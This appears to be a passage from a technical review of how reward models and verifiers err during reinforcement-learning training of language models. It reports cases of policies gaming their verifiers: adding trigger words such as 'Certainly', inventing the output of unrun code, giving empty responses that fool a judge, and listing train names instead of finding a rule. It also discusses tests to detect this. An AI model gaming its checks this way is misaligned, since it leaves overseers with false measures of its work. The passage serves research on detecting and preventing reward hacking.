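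Eisenstein and colleagues first tested them without training a policy. In *best-of-n* selection, a language model writes n responses and a reward model picks the one it scores highest. The other reward models then score that response. The table gives the average scores for TL;DR with the 3-billion-parameter reward models.

| Responses to choose from | Model that chose | Models with the same pretraining seed | Models with a different pretraining seed |
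|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.673 | 0.673 | 0.673 |
| 4 | 1.780 | 1.663 | 1.513 |
| 16 | 2.449 | 2.256 | 2.023 |
| 64 | 2.881 | 2.631 | 2.349 |

With one response there is nothing to choose, so the gap is zero. With 64 responses, the gap is 0.53 against models with a different pretraining seed and 0.25 against models with the same one. A tester who changed only the fine-tuning seed would therefore have found less than half of the larger gap. Bigger reward models did not remove this difference. Across the three sizes and the two tasks with published scores, TL;DR and Helpfulness, the gap against models with the same pretraining seed was 27% to 59% of the gap against models with a different one at the highest n.

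Optimising for one reward model raised the other models' scores at every step, so the abstract's statement that it does not improve the score from another model is too strong. In the table, the chosen summaries' improvement under models with a different pretraining seed is 76% of their improvement under the model that chose them, for 4, 16 and 64 responses alike.

A simple model of selection explains the constant share. It assumes that each score is the sum of a part shared by all the reward models and an independent part specific to the choosing model, both normally distributed. Picking the highest total then raises each part in proportion to its share of the variance, whatever the number of responses. If this explanation is right, 24% of the variance in the scores is specific to the choosing model. The other 76% is only an upper limit on the real improvement, because it includes any errors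 that the reward models share.

Best-of-n selection therefore produces a gap even though the policy learns nothing, just as a leaky test suite can select mistakes that a model already makes. Two 3-billion-parameter models with different pretraining seeds also differed in their choices, picking the same summary out of 16 only 40% of the time, compared with 57% for two models with the same pretraining seed and about 6% for random choice.

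Reinforcement learning then increased the disagreement between reward models. During training on TL;DR, Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five summaries per post every 2,000 steps and measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. The correlation fell as training went on, and it fell most when the penalty for moving away from the starting policy was weak. It was also lower for pairs with different pretraining seeds. The reward models scored these new summaries differently because the preference data had not determined how they should be scored.

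Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that Bai and colleagues' split-data test may have understated how far the policy was exploiting its reward model, because the preference models were pretrained on the same data. Neither study changed both the preference data and the pretraining seed. Changing both would probably have produced a larger gap than changing either alone.

### Training against an ensemble

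If reward models make different mistakes, a policy trained against several of them should be less able to exploit any one. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested three ways of combining the scores from five reward models: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

Suppose the five models score a bad response 9, 1, 1, 1 and 1, and all score a better response 2.5. Ranking by the mean puts the bad response first, by 2.6 to 2.5, while ranking by the minimum puts the better one first, by 2.5 to 1. Subtracting a tenth of the variance from the mean lowers the bad response's score to about 1.6 and leaves the other at 2.5, so the better response again ranks first.

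Coste and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges to label the preference data, then mislabelled 25% of the comparisons to imitate human disagreement. They trained the five smaller reward models on these labels for five epochs. In best-of-n selection with up to 12,500 responses, ensembles improved the final quality, as scored by the 7-billion-parameter model, by about 30% without label noise and by up to 75% with it. With noisy labels, quality still declined eventually when they used the ensemble's mean score, but not with either of the more cautious rules.

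Label noise also made the five reward models' scores differ more from the start. When a policy trained by reinforcement learning to maximise their mean score, the variance between those scores grew by a factor of about 2.5. With the variance penalty, it grew by only about 20%. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules still needed a small penalty for moving away from the starting policy to prevent a decline. Training against a single reward model needed a penalty 20 times larger, which noticeably reduced the policy's final quality.

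All five reward models trained on the same wrong labels, and differed only in the order of the data and the initialisation of the layer that produces the score. They could have learned the same errors, and disagreement between them would not reveal errors they share. To detect such errors, a tester would have to draw a new set of wrong labels for the held-out reward model. Every reward model in an ensemble also becomes part of the training verifier, so at least one has to be left out to serve as the held-out verifier.

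Eisenstein and colleagues compared ensembles whose five members had different pretraining seeds with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning. In best-of-64 selection on TL;DR, a larger reward model preferred the chosen summary to the starting policy's in 90.0% of cases with the pretraining ensembles, 87.3% with the fine-tuning ensembles and 85.3% with a single reward model. The next table shows how the choice affected reinforcement learning on Helpfulness with the smallest reward models, measured by the larger model's average score for the trained policy.

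| Penalty for moving away from the starting policy | Single reward model | Different fine-tuning seeds | Different pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

When the penalty was weak, the policy could move far enough to exploit its reward model, and the ensemble with different pretraining seeds was much more robust. The choice of ensemble hardly mattered when the penalty was strong. Reward models that start from the same pretrained model inherit the same features, including misleading ones, so the policy can exploit the same weakness in all five. Separately pretrained reward models share fewer errors, so more of their errors cancel in the average.

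Even these ensembles could not prevent the policy from learning features that all their members wrongly rewarded. On Helpfulness, the share of answers in list format rose from about 8% in the preference data to roughly 50% after training against the ensemble. Summaries on TL;DR doubled in length, while news summaries became shorter and left out numbers.

The result also depended on the evaluator. The larger reward model was trained on the same preference data. PaLM 2, a language model that was not, detected more cases in which further optimisation made the responses worse. Coste and colleagues reported that cautious ensembles practically eliminated this problem in best-of-n selection. Their labels came from another reward model, whereas Eisenstein and colleagues used human labels, which may reflect annotators' habits that every reward model learns.

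### Averaging the weights

An ensemble of five reward models has to score every response five times. In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned several reward models and averaged their weights, so that only one model has to score each response. They aimed to reduce errors on unfamiliar responses and errors caused by inconsistent labels. They note that human labellers often rely on simple criteria such as length and bullet points.

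Weight averaging usually performed about as well as ensembling, which averages the models' predictions. But when labels were corrupted, Ramé and colleagues found that an ensemble keeps what its members have memorised, while weight averaging favours features that recur across runs and generalises better. This advantage grew with distance from the training data.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a reward model uses a feature by multiplying two parameters, one that detects the feature and one that turns it into a score. Both equal 1 in a run that learned the feature and 0 in a run that did not. If all five runs learned the feature, it keeps its full strength of 1 whether we average the predictions or the weights. If only one run learned it, averaging the predictions gives it a strength of 1/5, while averaging the weights reduces each parameter to 1/5 and their product to 1/25.

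Now suppose all five runs memorised the same wrong label, each through a different feature. Every run repeats the label, so the ensemble does too, with a combined strength of 5 × 1/5 = 1. After weight averaging, the features' combined strength is only 5 × 1/25 = 1/5, so the evidence from the other labels can more easily outweigh them. Real networks are more complicated, but the example shows why a vote among five reward models does not remove an error that all of them have memorised.

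Weight averaging offers less protection if the wrong labels follow a pattern. If labellers consistently prefer long answers, every run can learn length as a feature, and averaging then does not weaken it. Unlike ensembles, weight averaging is also limited to reward models that started from the same pretrained model, so it cannot use the greater variety that comes from different pretraining seeds.

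### What a gold reward model measures

Coste and colleagues' set-up, in which one reward model replaces human judges, comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Gao and colleagues called this model the *gold* reward model and used it to label the training data for a smaller *proxy* reward model. They then trained the policy to optimise the proxy's score. In such experiments, the gold score typically rises at first and then falls while the proxy score keeps rising, a pattern called *overoptimisation*.

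In this simulation the gold model is right by definition, so the difference between the proxy and gold scores measures all of the proxy's errors that the policy has exploited. Comparing the proxy with a sibling, a second proxy trained in the same way, reveals only the errors that the two do not share. Suppose that training improves the policy by 3.0 points under its own proxy, 2.2 under a sibling and 1.5 under the gold model, all on the same scale. The seed gap, which is the difference between the proxy and its sibling, is 0.8 points. The remaining 0.7 points of false improvement come from errors that both proxies share.

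Comparison with a gold model is easy to confuse with comparison with a second verifier that has the same error rate. The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes the gold model in Gao and colleagues' experiment as a "held-out reference reward model". But the gold model produced the labels used to train the proxy, so it is the target of training rather than a second verifier.

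A reward model can be correct by definition only in a simulation. A larger reward model or a prompted judge can be more accurate than the proxy, but it still makes errors and may be stricter. A sibling reward model is therefore better for detecting errors particular to one reward model, while a more accurate evaluator is better for judging whether the policy has really improved.

### Held-out scoring since 2025

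Recent studies more often test policies with a stronger or independent evaluator than with a sibling. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained policies with rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer, and tracked a separate gold score. On medical questions, both scores rose until about step 240, when the gold score peaked at 31.2%. The gold score then fell while the training score kept rising to 72%, widening the gap from 29 to 44 points. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps. The 29-point medical gap at the peak may largely reflect a stricter gold score, so the later fall in the gold score is better evidence that the policy was exploiting the training rubrics.

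*AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) used disagreement between reward models during training. For each prompt, every member of an ensemble voted for the best of 20 responses. If the votes were spread widely, a more reliable "oracle" reward model labelled a pair of responses for training. If the members mostly agreed, the ensemble supplied the label. This reduced the number of oracle labels needed, but a mistake shared by all the members would produce no disagreement, so the oracle would not be used to correct it.

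The first evaluation measured the trained policies' win rate against the starting model on held-out prompts, with the oracle as judge. The prompts were new, but the oracle had supplied training labels, so a policy that had learned its mistakes would still have scored well. The second evaluation used AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark whose external judge had played no part in training. This evaluation can reveal that a policy has adapted to the oracle, but the two judges differ in more than their mistakes.

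Robotics researchers have begun to run similar tests. *CriticHack* (2026) examined reward models that judge a robot's behaviour from images. Before training started, it predicted which errors the policy would amplify, and then checked the predictions against the results of full reinforcement learning.

Some training methods update the reward model as the policy changes. Bai and colleagues retrained theirs about once a week on comparisons of the latest policies' responses. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling* retrains the reward model after every few policy updates and gives more weight to comparisons that resemble the current policy's responses. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), retraining with new human feedback can slow overoptimisation, but each round helps less than the one before.

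Retraining a reward model changes its errors, so the policy may have learned a habit that an early version rewarded but the latest does not. A tester should save every version of the reward model and use each one to score the policy checkpoint from the end of training against that version. The tester also needs to update the held-out reward model the same number of times, using new comparisons collected separately for it. Otherwise it will be less accurate on the policy's latest responses, and the gap between the two reward models' scores will partly reflect its outdated training data.

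## When a zero gap hides a wrong target

Reward models that share preference labels or pretraining also share errors, and those errors cancel when we subtract one score from the other. The same is true of any two verifiers. For two possible answers, the gap is 2(E[en] − E[en′]), where e, n and n′ mark the errors of the model, the training verifier A and the held-out verifier B. Suppose the model is right everywhere except on a random fraction m of A's errors, so that E[en] = mε. B is wrong on some of the same items. If the correlation between the two verifiers' errors is ρ, then E[en′] = m[ε² + ρε(1 − ε)], and subtracting gives

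gap = 2mε(1 − ε)(1 − ρ).

This ρ compares two verifiers, whereas the earlier one compared two markings by the same verifier. The table shows its effect on a model that has memorised half of A's errors, when each verifier is wrong on 20% of items.

| Correlation ρ | Agreement with A | Agreement with B | True accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.16 |
| 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.12 |
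| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.08 |
| 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |

The verifiers' disagreement rate shrinks by the same factor, 1 − ρ, so dividing the gap by that rate still gives m = 0.5 as long as ρ is below 1. But fewer disputed items make the estimate less precise. Detecting a memorised fraction of 0.1 takes about 2,500 items with independent verifiers and 10,000 when ρ = 0.75.

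The division also assumes that the model memorised shared and unshared errors equally often, which is unlikely if the shared errors follow a rule. With ρ = 0.75, both verifiers are wrong on 16% of items, and each is wrong alone on another 4%. A model that learned all the shared errors and none of the others would be only 84% accurate, but it would agree with each verifier on 96% of items, so the gap would be zero. A tester who knew that each verifier was wrong on 20% of items could still detect the problem, because a model can't agree with a verifier on more than 80% of items without repeating some of that verifier's errors. The error rates of real verifiers are often unknown, however.

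### How many errors real judges share

Judge models tend to make the same mistakes even when different companies built them. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured how often judges chose the worse of two responses. The last column applies the formula to the earlier example, with ε = 0.2 and m = 0.5.

| Pair of judges | Error correlation | Gap in the example |
|---|---|---|
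| Same model and training method, different training seed | 0.36–0.39 | 0.10 |
| GPT, Claude and Grok models (average of the three pairs) | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| One frontier model and one small open model | 0.07 | 0.15 |

Changing only the training seed would therefore hide more than a third of the gap. Choosing another provider may not help either. On the same 400 comparisons, the average correlation was 0.42 between frontier judges from different providers and 0.40 between three Gemini models. When one of the GPT, Claude and Grok judges was wrong, another was wrong 64% of the time, 7.7 times the rate expected if their errors were independent. Pairing a frontier judge with a small open one avoids most of this overlap, but their error rates were about 11% and 34%, so they are not matched verifiers.

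*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found a similar pattern in nine judges from seven model families. The judges had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 human annotators. Correlations between pairs of judges ranged from 0.16 to 0.60, with a mean of 0.39. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

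Some items are hard for every judge, which explains part of this overlap but not all of it. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for how difficult each item was for the other frontier judges, the average correlation between frontier judges fell from about 0.46 to 0.28.

Neither study trained a model against one judge and scored it with another. The correlations come from fixed sets of items and may change once a model learns to produce outputs that a judge wrongly accepts.

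### Errors that a model can trigger

Egashira and colleagues provide the clearest evidence of how a model learns such outputs. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Because a program can check these answers perfectly, the researchers could add one chosen error at a time to a correct verifier and track both the reward and the true accuracy. They trained for 500 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, using four attempts at each of 64 new questions per step.

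The table compares the effects of random and systematic errors on each trained model's accuracy (%) on 500 new questions. Before training, Qwen scored 20.6% and OLMo 16.2%.

| Verifier's error | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts 20% of wrong answers at random | 84.0 | 89.7 |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects 20% of correct answers at random | 85.3 | 89.2 |
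| Rejects 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common equation format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct value | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Egashira and colleagues sort the outcomes other than normal learning into three kinds. In a *delay*, the model learns more slowly but ends up about as accurate as after clean training. In a *plateau*, accuracy improves and then stops at a lower level. In a *collapse*, accuracy eventually falls, often to almost zero. They class the random errors as delays, but that label understates the harm to OLMo's run with half of its correct answers rejected, which finished 13.5 points below the clean run.

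Systematic false negatives usually only delayed learning, because the model could learn to avoid them. In an extreme test, the verifier rejected every correct answer written in English. Qwen switched to Chinese, while OLMo added repetitive words that made the language detector misidentify the language. Both then learned arithmetic.

Systematic false positives did the most damage. When the verifier accepted approximate answers, its false-positive rate rose to nearly 100% by about step 50. After that, almost every attempt earned the same reward, so the advantages were close to zero and the model had little to learn from.

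Egashira and colleagues saw broadly the same pattern when they repeated the main experiments with three run seeds, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter model. But they invented the errors and tested them on a single kind of problem, so the experiments show what a systematic error can do but don't measure how often real verifiers have errors like these.

### Why "Certainly" and "python" had different effects

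Models trained with the "Certainly" trigger began their responses with the word and mostly continued with sound arithmetic. Since every response now earned full marks, the reward no longer favoured correct answers. Given 16 attempts at each question, the Qwen model trained this way solved 90.0% of the questions at least once, compared with 91.0% after clean training, so it had not lost the ability to solve them.

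With the "python" trigger, the models wrote code they could not run and then made up its output. The reward therefore reinforced a way of answering that produced wrong results.

The trigger's conditional advantage, which is positive when responses containing it are better than average, captures this difference. Egashira and colleagues trained a separate model for each of about 60 three-token phrases and found that the outcome also depended on how often the untrained model used the phrase:

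- A frequent phrase with a negative conditional advantage usually caused a collapse, as "reason step by" did.
- A rare phrase with a negative conditional advantage tended to disappear during training and do little harm, as with "let me verify".
- A phrase with a positive conditional advantage tended to cause a plateau, even if it was rare at first. "To the result" appeared in 12.1% of the original responses and "add the first" in 5.1%, and the true reward ended at 0.68 and 0.72.

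The same error can therefore ruin one model without affecting another. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so that trigger had no effect on it. Even if one model trained on a verifier without trouble, a tester cannot assume that the verifier is safe for another.

The verifier's initial error rate is not a reliable guide either. Egashira and colleagues took the verifier that accepted approximate answers and changed it to accept errors only above the correct value, or only below it. If the answer is 80 and the tolerance is 10%, the original verifier accepts anything from 72 to 88, while one that allows only errors above the correct value accepts 80 to 88. The one-sided verifier accepts fewer wrong answers at the start, but training with it gave worse results, especially for OLMo. This is probably because it consistently rewards errors in one direction, while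 the original favours neither.

The gap in this case also depends on the choice of held-out verifier. A model that has learned to overestimate would score badly with a held-out verifier that tolerates only underestimates, so the gap would be large, but it would be zero if the held-out verifier tolerated overestimates like the training verifier.

### Triggers that work only some of the time

A model has less to gain from exploiting a trigger if the verifier does not always respond to it. If the trigger works 80% of the time, a wrong answer containing "python" earns an average of 0.8, while a correct answer always earns 1. At 80%, training no longer collapsed completely, but it was much slower. Qwen's accuracy fell at first, as before, then began to recover after about step 100 but stayed below the level reached in clean training. At 50%, the models stopped exploiting the trigger. Triggers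 that had caused a plateau also did less harm as they became less reliable.

Some rules are perfectly consistent but hard for a model to exploit. In an appendix, Egashira and colleagues describe a verifier that accepted any response whose length fell within a certain range. A model cannot easily control its exact length, and in most of these runs the false-positive rate stayed below 30% and training was only delayed. Such a verifier is close to fixed noise that a model cannot learn. The exceptions were wide ranges and ranges around 300, the average length that responses reached in clean training. In those runs the false-positive rate rose to about 50% and the results looked more like a plateau.

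None of these experiments tests whether a model memorises individual errors, because each model trained for a single epoch and no question was repeated.

### Why new random flips do not expose a trigger

Suppose verifier A accepts every response containing "Certainly" and then reverses 10% of its verdicts, using a hash to decide which ones. The tester builds verifier B by changing the seed of the hash. A model that always writes "Certainly" will score about 90% with both verifiers, so the gap is zero even if the model answers only 64.3% of new questions correctly.

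The new seed changes the flips but not the trigger phrase. If the tester also gave B a different trigger phrase, one that the model never uses, B would accept about 61% of the responses, and the gap would be 29 points.

Replacing a real verifier with a simulation of its error rate would also be a mistake. A tester might find that a judge is wrong on 10% of outputs, simulate two verifiers that each flip 10% of verdicts at random, and train a model that shows no gap. That result would not show whether a model could learn to fool the actual judge.

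In one experiment with real judges, even a more accurate evaluator missed the problem. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained a policy using a judge that had learned to imitate a stronger judge's reasoning. Both judges scored the policy highly, and only reading the outputs by hand revealed that it was deceiving them. When the training judge had not learned from the stronger judge's reasoning, the two judges' scores diverged.

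### Checking a small sample by hand

The most direct way to find shared errors is to have someone determine the correct verdict for a sample of the trained model's outputs. The sample should include outputs that both verifiers accept, because these contribute nothing to the gap.

A tester can detect a severe problem with very few labels. If 36% of the accepted outputs are wrong, as in the "Certainly" example without the random flips, the chance that ten randomly chosen ones are all correct is about 1%. If only 5% are wrong, a random sample of 25 will contain no wrong outputs 28% of the time, and a sample of 100 less than 1% of the time. If the tester checks a random sample of 100 and finds no errors, they can be 95% confident that no more than about 3% of accepted outputs are wrong.

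Estimating ρ takes more labels. With 400 labelled comparisons, Hossain and colleagues got a 95% interval for ρ of 0.42 to 0.68 for the GPT, Claude and Grok judges. In the example with m = 0.5, that range corresponds to gaps from 0.09 down to 0.05. They found that about 25 to 100 trusted labels were enough to update their method for discounting judges that err together, but that is easier than measuring ρ precisely.

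The labels do not have to be perfect. Randomly reversing up to 10% of the reference labels changed the average correlation among ten open-model judges only from 0.208 to 0.226. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that systematic mistakes are more dangerous. If the people who check the sample share the judges' preference for confident or well-formatted answers, their labels will hide the judges' errors.

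### Using a verifier built by a different method

A held-out verifier is more likely to expose a shared weakness if it checks the answer in a different way. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the logic benchmark on which models learned to list labels instead of finding a rule. In each puzzle, a model sees several trains and has to find the rule that separates the eastbound ones from the rest. A good answer might be that a train is eastbound if it has a red car, but the usual verifier also accepts a list of the eastbound trains by name.

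Helff and colleagues built a second verifier that changes the trains' names but keeps their properties, so it accepts the rule about red cars and rejects the list of names. A second copy of the usual verifier would not have helped, because it would accept the same lists.

They then trained two copies of a model with the same procedure but with different verifiers supplying the reward. With the usual verifier, a gap between the two scores appeared partway through training and kept growing, while with the renaming verifier it stayed near zero. Because only the verifier differed, this is good evidence that the usual verifier's weakness caused the shortcut.

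Renaming exposes only answers that depend on names, so the method can miss other wrong answers. For example, if every eastbound train in a puzzle happens to have both a red car and a short car, a rule about either will pass both checks, even if only one is the intended rule. The experiments also cover only one family of puzzles.

A stricter verifier of the same general kind can also help, as long as the tester does not treat the difference between the two verifiers' results as a seed gap. Part of that difference will come from strictness, as in Zhang's comparison of the two MBPP test suites.

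### Measuring error rates during training

If a verifier's errors are purely random, its false-positive and false-negative rates stay the same throughout training, because the model cannot learn to trigger or avoid the errors. A systematic error can become more common as the model learns to trigger it. A changing error rate is therefore a useful warning of systematic errors, even when two verifiers agree.

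The tester needs to save outputs from several points in training and have someone check a sample from each. One early check is not enough, as the one-sided tolerance shows. Checking only at the end would reveal the problem but waste most of the run, since the approximate-answer verifier was accepting nearly everything after a tenth of the steps.

A tester may need more than one training run. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment on mathematics problems in which five of ten runs collapsed after the model learned to fool a judge, mostly with empty responses, which it settled on within about 170 steps. A tester who trained only one model would have had an even chance of missing this failure.

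A change in the error rate does not prove that the model is exploiting the verifier, since a stronger model's mistakes may be harder to spot. The model trained on clean marks is again the comparison.

### Looking for what accepted wrong outputs share

If the checks find wrong outputs that the verifier accepted, the tester can compare them with wrong outputs that it rejected and count how often each phrase, format or range of lengths appears in each group. If "Certainly" opens 90% of the accepted wrong responses and 5% of the rejected ones, it is a strong candidate for the cause of the verifier's errors.

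With thousands of possible phrases, some will be more common in one group by chance. The tester should therefore add the suspected phrase to a new set of rejected responses, change nothing else, and run the verifier again. If it now accepts them, the phrase is a trigger. The tester can also do the reverse, removing the phrase from accepted wrong responses to see whether the verifier then rejects them.

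A tester can also run this search before training. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* generates wrong answers of known types and compares the verdicts of a lenient verifier with those of a strict one. In a small test, the Math-Verify library accepted 10 of 60 answers that the strict verifier classed as wrong. It accepted all ten answers of one type, in which the correct value appeared in the text but was not stated as the final answer, and rejected all the others. The overall acceptance rate of 17% would not have shown this pattern. Whether accepting these ten answers is an error depends on the task's rules.

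Searching for one common feature works less well when each problem has its own weakness, as in Zhang's leaky test suites. In such cases, the tester has to look for problems on which the verifier accepts many wrong outputs.

### Alternating with a true verifier

If an accurate verifier is available but impractical to use at every training step, the tester can use it for some of them. When Egashira and colleagues used a correct verifier once every ten steps, most runs that would otherwise have plateaued kept improving, but with a delay. The "python" trigger still caused a collapse at that frequency, only slightly more slowly. Using the correct verifier every second step prevented the collapse.

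Over 500 steps of 256 responses each, these schedules require 12,800 and 64,000 correct verdicts. Obtaining that many is easy for arithmetic but impractical for anything a person has to mark.

In most cases the models kept using the trigger. They learned to combine it with correct reasoning, so the imperfect verifier accepted every response. The advantages computed from its rewards then fell to zero, and only the steps with the correct verifier changed the model.

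Higher accuracy can make the seed gap misleadingly small. Suppose a model always writes "Certainly" and its accuracy rises from 64% to 90%. Its score with the training verifier is still 100%, but its score with a verifier that has a different trigger also rises from 64% to 90%. The gap shrinks from 36 points to 10, although the habit is as strong as before. On harder questions, where the model is wrong more often, the training verifier would still accept every answer.

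### The wider evidence

Gupta and Joshi conclude from their 58 studies that the kind of error matters more than its rate. Random errors mostly slow down learning, while false positives that the model can trigger lead to plateaus or collapse. They treat wrong entries in an answer key as a third kind, which the model cannot exploit but which gradually reduces accuracy. That label is questionable when training repeats the same problems, because a model can then earn rewards by memorising the wrong entries. A seed gap detects these errors best, since a second key is unlikely to contain the same ones.

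The evidence comes from a narrow range of models and tasks. Of the 46 studies that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and most tasks were mathematical. Only seven studies tested a defence against exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models.

To make future studies easier to compare, Gupta and Joshi propose a reporting protocol. Its main items are as follows.

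| Subject | What to report |
|---|---|
| Verifier | Its version and settings, with separate details of whatever marks the final evaluation |
| Errors | Both error rates on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training, the structure of the errors, and the results of attempts to fool a model-based verifier |
| Training | The true reward beside the training reward, variation between seeds, and success rates for one attempt and for several |
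| Evaluation | More than one model family, comparison runs with random and format-only rewards, benchmarks newer than the model, and results by problem and category |
| Data | Checks of the answer key, and the verifier's verdicts and code |

The protocol does not require a second verifier with the same error rate. But if researchers also released the marked outputs, others could run another verifier on them and calculate the gap without retraining the model.

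Gupta and Joshi explain many conflicts between studies by differences in error type or training length, but they leave four disagreements open. One concerns random rewards, which raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Researchers have attributed the gain from random rewards to a side effect of the training algorithm, to test problems the model had already seen, and to the strength of the original model. Whatever the cause, higher benchmark accuracy does not show that the model learned from correct marks, even if the seed gap is zero.

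Another dispute is about models that use their own confidence as the reward. Training with this reward was stable in short runs but collapsed in longer ones, and there is no independent answer key to check the reward against.

Researchers also disagree about whether combining judges can correct for their shared errors. One method improved on majority voting in most tests, but Kohli found that standard methods recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlated errors. Neither study used the combined judges to train a model.

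The fourth disagreement is over which verifier to choose. Plesner and colleagues advise prioritising precision, the share of accepted outputs that are correct, while Rad and colleagues' analysis favours the verifier with the highest J, which counts false positives and false negatives equally. Both measures are averages, so before training neither would have distinguished a verifier that accepts "python" from one that makes the same number of mistakes at random.
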